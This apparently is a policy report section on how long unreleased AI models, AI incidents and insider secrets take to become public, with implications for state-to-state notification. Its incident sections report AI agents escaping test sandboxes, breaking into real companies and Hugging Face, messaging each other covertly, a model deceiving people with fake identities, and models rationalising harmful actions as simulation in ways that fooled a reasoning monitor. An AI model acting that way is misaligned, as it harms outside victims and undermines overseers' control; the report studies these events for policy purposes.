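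In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20 per cent expected a public release. One participant described a company training a large model, never releasing it, and selling cheaper models distilled from it. A rival could then test only the cheaper models.

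Even a full release may not reveal every version of a model or how the developer uses it. Delaney and colleagues note that companies also keep versions without the usual safety filters, and Anthropic used one to test how far Mythos Preview could help people with virology. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates unreleased models from models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, whether or not the public can use them. A receiving state might see a model's release and still not know that the model had been running the developer's experiments.

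Models that are never released weaken late checking more than models that are released slowly. Suppose the concealed models that are eventually released come out after two months on average, and a receiving state has to learn of a model within eight months to respond in time. If one concealed model in ten is never released, the state learns in time in 88 per cent of cases. If four in ten are never released, this falls to 59 per cent, and halving the average delay would raise it only to 60 per cent.

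### What a proof reveals about the model behind it

Work done with a withheld model can still reveal that the model exists. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

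A rival government can therefore run the checks itself, without having to trust Anthropic, and conclude that Claude, with an expert's help, can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Public forecasts would have led it to expect much less. Before the announcement, a panel of successful forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems.

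Anthropic's earlier work had not led it to expect the proof either. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had made progress on a related problem, but that the company did not expect the same techniques to prove the hypothesis. If the developer cannot predict what its own model will soon achieve, its government cannot be expected to include it in a notification.

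The proof sets a minimum for Claude's mathematical ability, but people disagree about what it implies for other abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, compared it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might eventually produce weapons-grade uranium. Williams considers this possible, but thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. For a government worried about its power grid, the proof is evidence of the model's reasoning ability but not direct evidence of its skill at breaking into networks.

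It is also hard to tell how much of the work was Claude's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge recalls guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A rival with an equally good model but no mathematician like Alpöge might not have found the proof.

The model's date is even less clear. Alpöge's timeline of the advances runs from 6 October to 16 November, four days before the announcement, so the model existed by mid-November. It may have been the research version that Anthropic described in August, or a newer one. If a notification gave September as the end of training, the proof would not show whether that date was right.

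Outsiders learned almost nothing about the scale of the effort. The blog Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge did not disclose how much of Anthropic's computing power went into the proof. For the August result, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude produced 31 million tokens of output and, in the second of two sessions, coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half.

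In September, OpenAI disclosed similar figures for its solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it. They took about 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. That is roughly 4,000 times the output behind Anthropic's August result. But these figures measure how much each company used its model, not the compute used to train it.

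Developers also choose which results to publish and when. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the timing of the announcement "horrible" but adding, "I just could not live if I waited even longer". Scientists want credit for a discovery, which gives them a reason to publish besides sales.

Rivalry speeds up disclosure. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made a breakthrough on a problem related to Navier–Stokes on 15 August, after almost a year's work. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set an internal model to work on all the open ones. The model had found its proof by 5 September. OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, and Buckmaster rushed to release a version of his own team's results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*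 (2026) describes the model as significantly more capable than the company's GPT-6 Astra. Foreign governments therefore learned that OpenAI was withholding a stronger model three days after it had found the proof, but they did not learn how long OpenAI had had the model.

### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

Commercial competition is the main force that shortens the delay. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that companies earn back much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after release, before better models appear and profits shrink. If a model could earn most of its money over four months, holding it back for two of them would cost the developer about half of that income.

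That calculation changes if the model is worth more inside the company. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. Google already had an internal coding assistant, trained on its own data, that it did not offer to customers. Releasing a model also lets competitors train their own models on its outputs. These motives grow stronger as AI does more of the research, so developers may be least eager to release the models that a rival government most needs to know about.

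Safety can justify a delay too. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy of keeping public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders can use the stronger models to prepare before attackers get anything similar. This would be expensive and require discipline, and it could backfire if public models later improved suddenly, before society was ready. It is also a disadvantage for a receiving state abroad, whose own defenders may not get early access.

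Companies could also sell a withheld model's work without selling the model. Mills describes proposals to offer products for business, science and mathematics while keeping the model in-house. Customers would see some of what the model can do, and a rival government could learn from them, but it could not freely test the model itself.

Governments can also force a model off the market. According to GovAI, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the version of Mythos offered to trusted partners. The US government acted on security grounds, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a false notification, but a government could use the same power to hide one.

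New laws may reveal some information before a model's release. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their approach to the risks of internal use, with redactions, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including in developing other models. A rival government will see only what becomes public, and Delaney and colleagues recommend keeping some security details confidential.

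### American, Chinese and state projects

Almost all the evidence on delays is about American companies. miclchen's list covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the four companies in METR's exercise were also American. Neither source includes a comparable date for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, so the United States has less evidence than China for estimating how long a rival's models stay hidden.

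Given their current incentives, Chinese developers would probably release models sooner. Most leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, and a company behind the frontier gains little from withholding a model when its competitors already have better ones. Publishing the weights wins it users and attention. This could change if a Chinese company took the lead, since it would then have the same reasons as OpenAI or Anthropic to keep its best model for its own research. If a company that had published regularly suddenly stopped, that would be a warning sign, although it might equally have run short of chips or money.

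A military or intelligence agency has no customers to win, and its scientists may not be free to claim credit for a discovery. Its model could stay secret for as long as it was useful, so a receiving state that estimated its rival's exposure rate from the delays for commercial models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek would be far too confident that a military project would be exposed. Some state projects adapt a company's released model. Outsiders can then study the original, but not the extra training or secret data that make the military version dangerous.

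## AI incidents that were reported late, and what followed

In 2026, AI models from four American companies broke into outside organisations' computers while the companies were testing the models. The developers took between about a week and seven months to find out, and several of the victims hadn't noticed. The companies' dated accounts show how long these AI accidents took to come to light, and give some evidence of the consequences a developer faces for reporting one late.

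### One faulty test, four companies

Irregular, a security firm, builds hacking tests for AI developers. In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of text. Developers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking to see what the model can do without them. In the first half of 2026, a misconfiguration left some of the test machines connected to the internet, although the models were told they had no access.

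Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into real companies' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password from one of them to get further into a security company's network. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

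The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced a similar incident, and found all three the next day in a search of 141,006 test runs. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found test runs that an earlier search had missed. Among them was a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September. A much wider search, covering about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

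The other three companies disclosed their cases separately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from the same fault, and that it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it told Irregular. Both accounts could be true if Irregular then warned its other clients.

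On 7 August, when the other three cases were already public, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether any more of its clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case stayed out of the news for six more weeks.

Constantin points out that four independent escapes would be stronger evidence about the models than a single badly configured test, which is a problem with a supplier. A foreign government that only counted the announcements could have been misled for most of that summer.

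### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into it from inside OpenAI, looking for the answers to a hacking test. A technical report by OpenAI traces the incident almost day by day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages in OpenAI's internal software store |
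| 26 May | Agents get internet access through a flaw in the store, and an internal team notices unauthorised access around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator access, and take the store offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
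| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert inside OpenAI points to the same hacking test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
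| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

On 17 July OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about a break-in that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. But it is hard to say exactly when OpenAI as a company knew something was wrong. The staff on call in June had seen agents using the software store to exchange messages and move around the network, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

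OpenAI made a public disclosure within a day of connecting the two events. This is weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the address of OpenAI's software store in their records and would probably have identified the company without its help.

The first announcement was also incomplete. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. The agents' earlier use of Hugging Face accounts in May appears in the later technical report.

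### A false murder tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious incidents. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and found ways around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organisations publicly, partly because they had asked it not to.

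The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about a false tip they had received from an AI model. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for random webpages and carrying them out. On a police website about unsolved murders, it filled in a form suggesting that it might know something about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. They had had it for 81 days without recognising its significance.

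### How long the silences lasted

The table gives a range where only the month is known. It follows Constantin in dating the Google, Meta and OpenAI cases to May.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | Public learned | Total lag | Part of the lag after the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Irregular test | January | August | 9 September | 221–251 days | 9–39 days |
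| Three other Claude models, Irregular tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 120 days | 6 days |
| Meta and OpenAI models, Irregular tests | May | Late July | By 7 August | Up to 98 days | About two weeks at most |
| Gemini, Irregular tests | May | Late July | 18 September | 110–140 days | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | 1 day |
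| Claude Haiku 4.5, Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | 83 days | At least 2 days |

The incident with by far the shortest lag was the only one the victim noticed. In most of the others, nearly all the delay came before the incident was discovered. Anthropic did not know about its April break-in for up to 114 days, and announcing it on the day of discovery would have made it public only six days sooner.

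Google is the clearest exception. If Irregular told Google in late July, between a third and a half of the lag came after Google knew. Google may have wanted to finish its investigation or give the victims time to repair their systems, but Anthropic did much of this in a week.

Anthropic had stored the records of its April tests and found the break-ins within a day of starting to search, so the long delays did not come from any great difficulty in finding the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of records afterwards, and that tests run by outside firms were the biggest gap.

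Even so, exposure can lead a company to look for incidents it does not know about. Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement prompted its search. The search found incidents that no victim had reported. Fear of being next may have been part of the motive, though Anthropic had also learned from OpenAI's case what to look for.

Without such a search, these incidents might never have been discovered. Of the four victims whose reactions are known, only Hugging Face had noticed anything wrong. If only a quarter of concealed incidents ever surfaced, a receiving state that initially saw a 30 per cent chance that its rival was hiding one could not lower that estimate below 24 per cent, however long the silence lasted. Four victims are too few to estimate the share reliably, and the true share is probably lower, because nobody can count incidents that both the victim and the developer missed.

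### Honest reports that turn out wrong

Later evidence exposed two errors in Anthropic's announcement of 30 July. The announcement listed three incidents when there had been four, and it described them as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, even when it acknowledged that it might do real harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July.

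If a state had sent the July account as a notification, its rival could have accused it of a false report within six weeks. Yet Anthropic made the errors partly because it wanted to publish quickly. A receiving state that treated every correction as proof of a lie would encourage its rival to delay reporting until it was certain, lengthening the exposure lag. The receiving state could instead ask for a short first report, with corrections to follow, and judge its rival by whether it issues those corrections itself.

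### What the law requires

California and the European Union both have rules of this kind. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed the bill shortly before it became law. A summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, gives the deadlines in the EU's code of practice.

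| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Companies that have signed the code |
| First report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Later reports | The developer may amend its report | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
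| Largest fine | $1 million | None in the code itself |

SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never checks its records cannot miss it. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of the four types require actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls and substantially increases the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

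None of the 2026 incidents seems to have injured anyone, so only the fourth type could apply. Lawyers could argue about the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking but not an escape from the test.

A foreign government would learn little even from a report that met the definition. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. The state's emergency office or attorney general may pass reports on, but must first consider trade secrets and national security.

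The largest fine under SB 53, $1 million, is small compared with the stakes. The law defines a catastrophe as, among other things, more than $1 billion in damage, a thousand times the fine. A "large" developer under the law has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 18 hours' revenue. Suppose concealing an accident is worth $1 million a month to a company, with an even chance of exposure and the 2 per cent monthly discount rate used earlier. The fine would then deter concealment only if exposure came within about 15 days.

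The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

Chinese developers also have reporting duties. Under 2023 rules summarised by the Future of Life Institute, they must remove illegal content, correct their models and report to the authorities. These rules mostly concern what a model tells its users, so they would not obviously cover a break-in during a test. Z.ai, a Chinese company, told the institute that it had contacts at government agencies and a procedure for reaching them within 24 hours. All these reports go to the Chinese government, which can decide what to tell anyone else.

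### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. In February 2026, within days of OpenAI releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused it of breaking this rule. OpenAI disputes the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

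OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's plan required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving its users or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

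California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan said the fines could be in the millions of dollars, depending on how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

The exposure lag here was only a few days, because OpenAI had published both the plan and its assessment of the model. The two sides still disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. States could have the same dispute, however early the evidence arrived, if a notification agreement used terms such as "dangerous capability" without specifying a test.

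### The official response

Officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to keep all records of the intrusion and of any earlier ones, warned that courts could penalise it for destroying evidence, and demanded that it stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it was able to run one safely. They also told OpenAI not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing.

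In their letter, the attorneys general complain mainly that OpenAI lost control of its agents, overlooked several warnings and did not realise what was happening until Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI. They do not accuse the company of hiding the incident, but they treat its ignorance as part of the offence. A receiving state could likewise remove the incentive not to look by holding its rival responsible for incidents that the rival should have known about.

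CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

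Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill names the intrusion as an example. However, the bill's reporting requirement covers only a short list of severe events that occur outside structured testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report the intrusion.

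In response to the incidents on government websites, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials met with Anthropic representatives.

Most of these costs arise when the accident becomes public, whoever reveals it, which can make silence more attractive. Suppose an accident costs a company 10 in lawsuits and lost customers once it is known, and there is a one-in-four chance that somebody else will reveal it if the company stays silent. Reporting costs 10, while silence costs 2.5 on average. The extra penalty for being caught concealing the accident would have to be 30 to make silence cost as much as reporting, or 10 if the chance of exposure were one in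 two.

It matters whether officials treat companies that come forward more gently than companies that are caught. The FTC sent demands to both OpenAI, which a victim was already investigating, and Anthropic, which had revealed break-ins that two of its victims had not noticed. If companies conclude that coming forward brings them no benefit, they may search their records less eagerly next time.

### Whether conduct changed

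OpenAI took stronger measures after the intrusion became public than it had before. After the alert of 27 June, staff let the test continue. After finding on 5 July that agents had taken over the software store, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet the next day. After 20 July, OpenAI disabled the test completely and cut the research systems' connections to the internet, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

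Publicity was probably only one reason for OpenAI's response. Breaking into another company is more serious than taking over an internal system, and OpenAI would have had to respond even if the break-in had stayed private. But OpenAI had twice responded only in a limited way after discovering a problem internally.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a case of misbehaviour by a model and who can stop a test or notify a victim. In September it published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, according to Fortune.

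Anthropic paused its hacking tests and some of its higher-risk training. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, and asked outside testers to check their network connections before every test. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff, and promised regular reports with clear criteria for what it would disclose. The October report followed, covering incidents so minor that the company might not have announced them a year earlier.

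These changes could shorten future lags, but every incident in the table predates them, so the table can't show whether they have. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

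### What companies can tell us about governments

If the United States had promised in January to notify China of every break-in by an AI model, it would have broken that promise without lying, because Anthropic itself did not learn of the January case until August. China could not have distinguished this from concealment. A state receiving such notifications should therefore expect delays of several months even from an honest rival, unless the rival's companies routinely check their records.

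In China, Xinhua covered Anthropic's July announcement the next day in *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Xinhua reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of theft of sensitive information, although Anthropic's own post describes a model extracting passwords and other credentials. A government relying on press summaries could easily misjudge how serious an incident was.

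All the companies in the table are American, so their incidents are not direct evidence of how soon a Chinese accident would become public. Competitors, journalists and state attorneys general watch American developers, and these companies were free to publish. A Chinese company that reported a similar break-in to its government might not be free to publish it.

The pressure on companies also depends on institutions that do not exist between countries. Fifteen attorneys general could threaten OpenAI with penalties for destroying evidence, and the FTC could demand documents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government could ask Washington for the records but not compel it to hand them over.

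The companies also had little to gain from secrecy beyond avoiding embarrassment, because their accidents gave them no advantage that disclosure would destroy. A government hiding a new hacking capability would have far more to lose by reporting it, so the fairly prompt disclosures in the table are probably a best case.

At least one government body has disclosed its own AI incident. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, according to Liu and Gold at CNN. The institute was partly to blame because it had deliberately given the model internet access. But the institute exists to publish findings about AI risks, and the disclosure revealed no military secrets. An intelligence agency would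 have strong reasons to stay silent about a similar incident.

It is unclear whether any of these incidents would have to go through the planned US-China incident channel. Elmgren and Koh propose a definition that covers only emergencies that need a large-scale response. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, but a false murder tip in a spam folder would not. If the two governments set the threshold that high, most accidents like those seen in 2026 would not count as missing notifications, and their late exposure would give neither government a reason to report more.

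## Staff departures, leaks and whistleblowers

The people who build an AI model know things that nobody can learn by testing the released version, such as which training runs failed and which models the company trained but never released. A few also know what the company told the government. Suppose a government tells its rival in March that no developer in the country has a model able to break into power grids. Tests of a released model might later show that the statement was false. An engineer with a copy of a warning that reached a minister in February could also show that the government knew this when it made the statement.

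Insiders helped expose the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, but only after years of silence. Insiders at AI companies have also often taken more than a year to speak out.

### What AI insiders have revealed

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker copied details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees at a company-wide meeting that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, from two people who spoke anonymously.

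OpenAI kept another secret, its agreement with departing employees, by making it expensive to reveal. Employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, traces the practice back to 2017. Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. In May he disclosed that the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not cancel anybody's shares.

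Altman also said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take shares back. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about the provision and approved it. A dispute over a false notification could easily depend on whether leaders knew it was false, and only people inside the government or company would have the evidence.

Even people with formal authority over a company may know less about it than its engineers do. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

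| What insiders revealed | When it happened | When the public learned | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | From about 2017 | May 2024 | Up to 7 years |
| OpenAI's board not told in advance about ChatGPT | November 2022 | May 2024 | 18 months |
| Theft of technical details from OpenAI | Early 2023 | July 2024 | 15–18 months |

More recent disclosures have mostly been anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. AIWI's collection of named cases is smaller, though it spans almost a decade. According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, the 16 safety cases involved Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Sources said, for example, that testing of flagship models had shrunk from months to days.

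In another of these cases, Meta allegedly submitted a specially tuned version of a model to benchmarks instead of the version it released. If so, a foreign government that used the published scores to estimate training compute would have based its estimate on the wrong model. AIWI relied on public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

In November 2026, people told Mills about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave no training dates, so nobody can work out the exposure lag, but a foreign government at least learned of the models while they were still secret.

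The clearest Chinese case concerns Huawei's Pangu Pro model. In early July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI published a technical comparison suggesting that Huawei had copied parts of the model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's AI laboratory said a day later that it had developed the model independently (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Someone claiming to be a Huawei employee then posted an account on GitHub, an American code-sharing website (Tech Edition, 2025). That person alleged that the team had used other companies' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek (Inside Telecom, *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*).

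ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, attributes the claim to a former employee instead. An anonymous post proves little when it is unclear whether the writer still worked at Huawei, or ever had. But the technical comparison came first, and readers could weigh the post's explanation against it.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light

There are too few AI cases to estimate how often secrets come out, but corporate fraud offers a larger sample. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it.

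The companies' own boards and managers revealed about a third of the frauds, often after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the rest, slightly more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 per cent, and journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each. The main securities regulator exposed only 7 per cent.

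Dyck and colleagues credit whoever started the process of exposing a fraud, who is not always the person the public remembers. For Enron, they name the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than the employee Sherron Watkins. They may also have missed employees who secretly tipped off a journalist, so their figure of 17 per cent for employees is probably too low.

This study could count only frauds that somebody had discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many stay hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, which made up about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Andersen collapsed, these companies faced stricter auditors and close examination by journalists and investors. The researchers counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when no company could have foreseen this scrutiny.

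The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If investigators found fraud at nine in 100 former Andersen clients and three in 100 other companies, these assumptions would imply that the true rate was nine in 100 everywhere and that ordinary scrutiny had caught only a third of the frauds.

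Dyck and colleagues also found that a third of frauds come to light, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 per cent. They tested the first assumption with eight measures of fraud and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse than other companies. The second assumption is almost certainly too generous, since even close scrutiny misses some frauds, and the true share would then be lower. The frauds in both studies are alleged, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

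With a one-in-three chance of exposure, the earlier penalty of 20 months' gain would deter concealment only if exposure came within about six months. If two-thirds of secrets never came out, a receiving state that began with a 30 per cent suspicion of concealment could not lower it below 22 per cent, however long it waited.

These figures cover every route to exposure. Combining the two studies suggests that employees are the first to expose only about 4 per cent of all frauds. If only employees could expose a concealed training run, and did so at that rate, exposure would have to follow in less than a month to deter it. This estimate is too pessimistic for a large run, which needs many more people than falsifying a set of accounts. But a military laboratory lacks the auditors and short sellers who look for trouble at listed companies.

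### More people, more time

If N people know a secret and each has the same small, independent chance of revealing it, the probability that it comes out within t years is

1 − e^(−Nmt)

where m is the rate at which each person talks, per year. The OpenAI breach gives a very rough idea of m. Suppose 400 people heard about the breach in April 2023. They kept it out of the press for 15 months, or about 500 years of one person's silence, before the first disclosure. That makes m about 0.2 per cent a year.

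| People who know | Chance of a leak within 1 year | Within 3 years | Average time to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 6% | 50 years |
| 20 | 4% | 11% | 25 years |
| 200 | 33% | 70% | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 | 86% | Over 99% | 6 months |

A large training run involves hundreds of people, so on these figures its existence would probably leak within a few years. But perhaps ten people know what a minister had read before signing the notification, so that information is less likely to leak, and only insiders can supply it.

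The table is also too optimistic, because colleagues do not decide independently. They have signed the same contracts, fear the same employer and often agree on whether the secret matters. For example, AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreements. If that number had grown steadily from 2017, the formula would give the agreements only a 3 per cent chance of staying secret until 2024. They did stay secret, apparently because every signer stood to lose a great deal by revealing them.

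Suppose a project is equally likely to have a staff that never talks or one that talks at twice the usual rate. The average leak rate per person stays the same, but the chance that a project of 200 people leaks within three years falls from 70 to 45 per cent. With 1,000 people it falls from over 99 to 50 per cent, and adding more people cannot raise it above 50. Any influence that all staff share has this effect, because extra leaks from a talkative staff mostly repeat what is already public, while a loyal staff reveals nothing.

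Once one person has spoken, others may follow. Less than a month after Kokotajlo disclosed what he had given up, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Those who follow add detail and corroboration, but they don't help expose a secret that nobody has begun to reveal.

### Protection and rewards at home

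American law protects few of the people who might warn about AI. California's SB 53 protects only those who report a "catastrophic" risk, such as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

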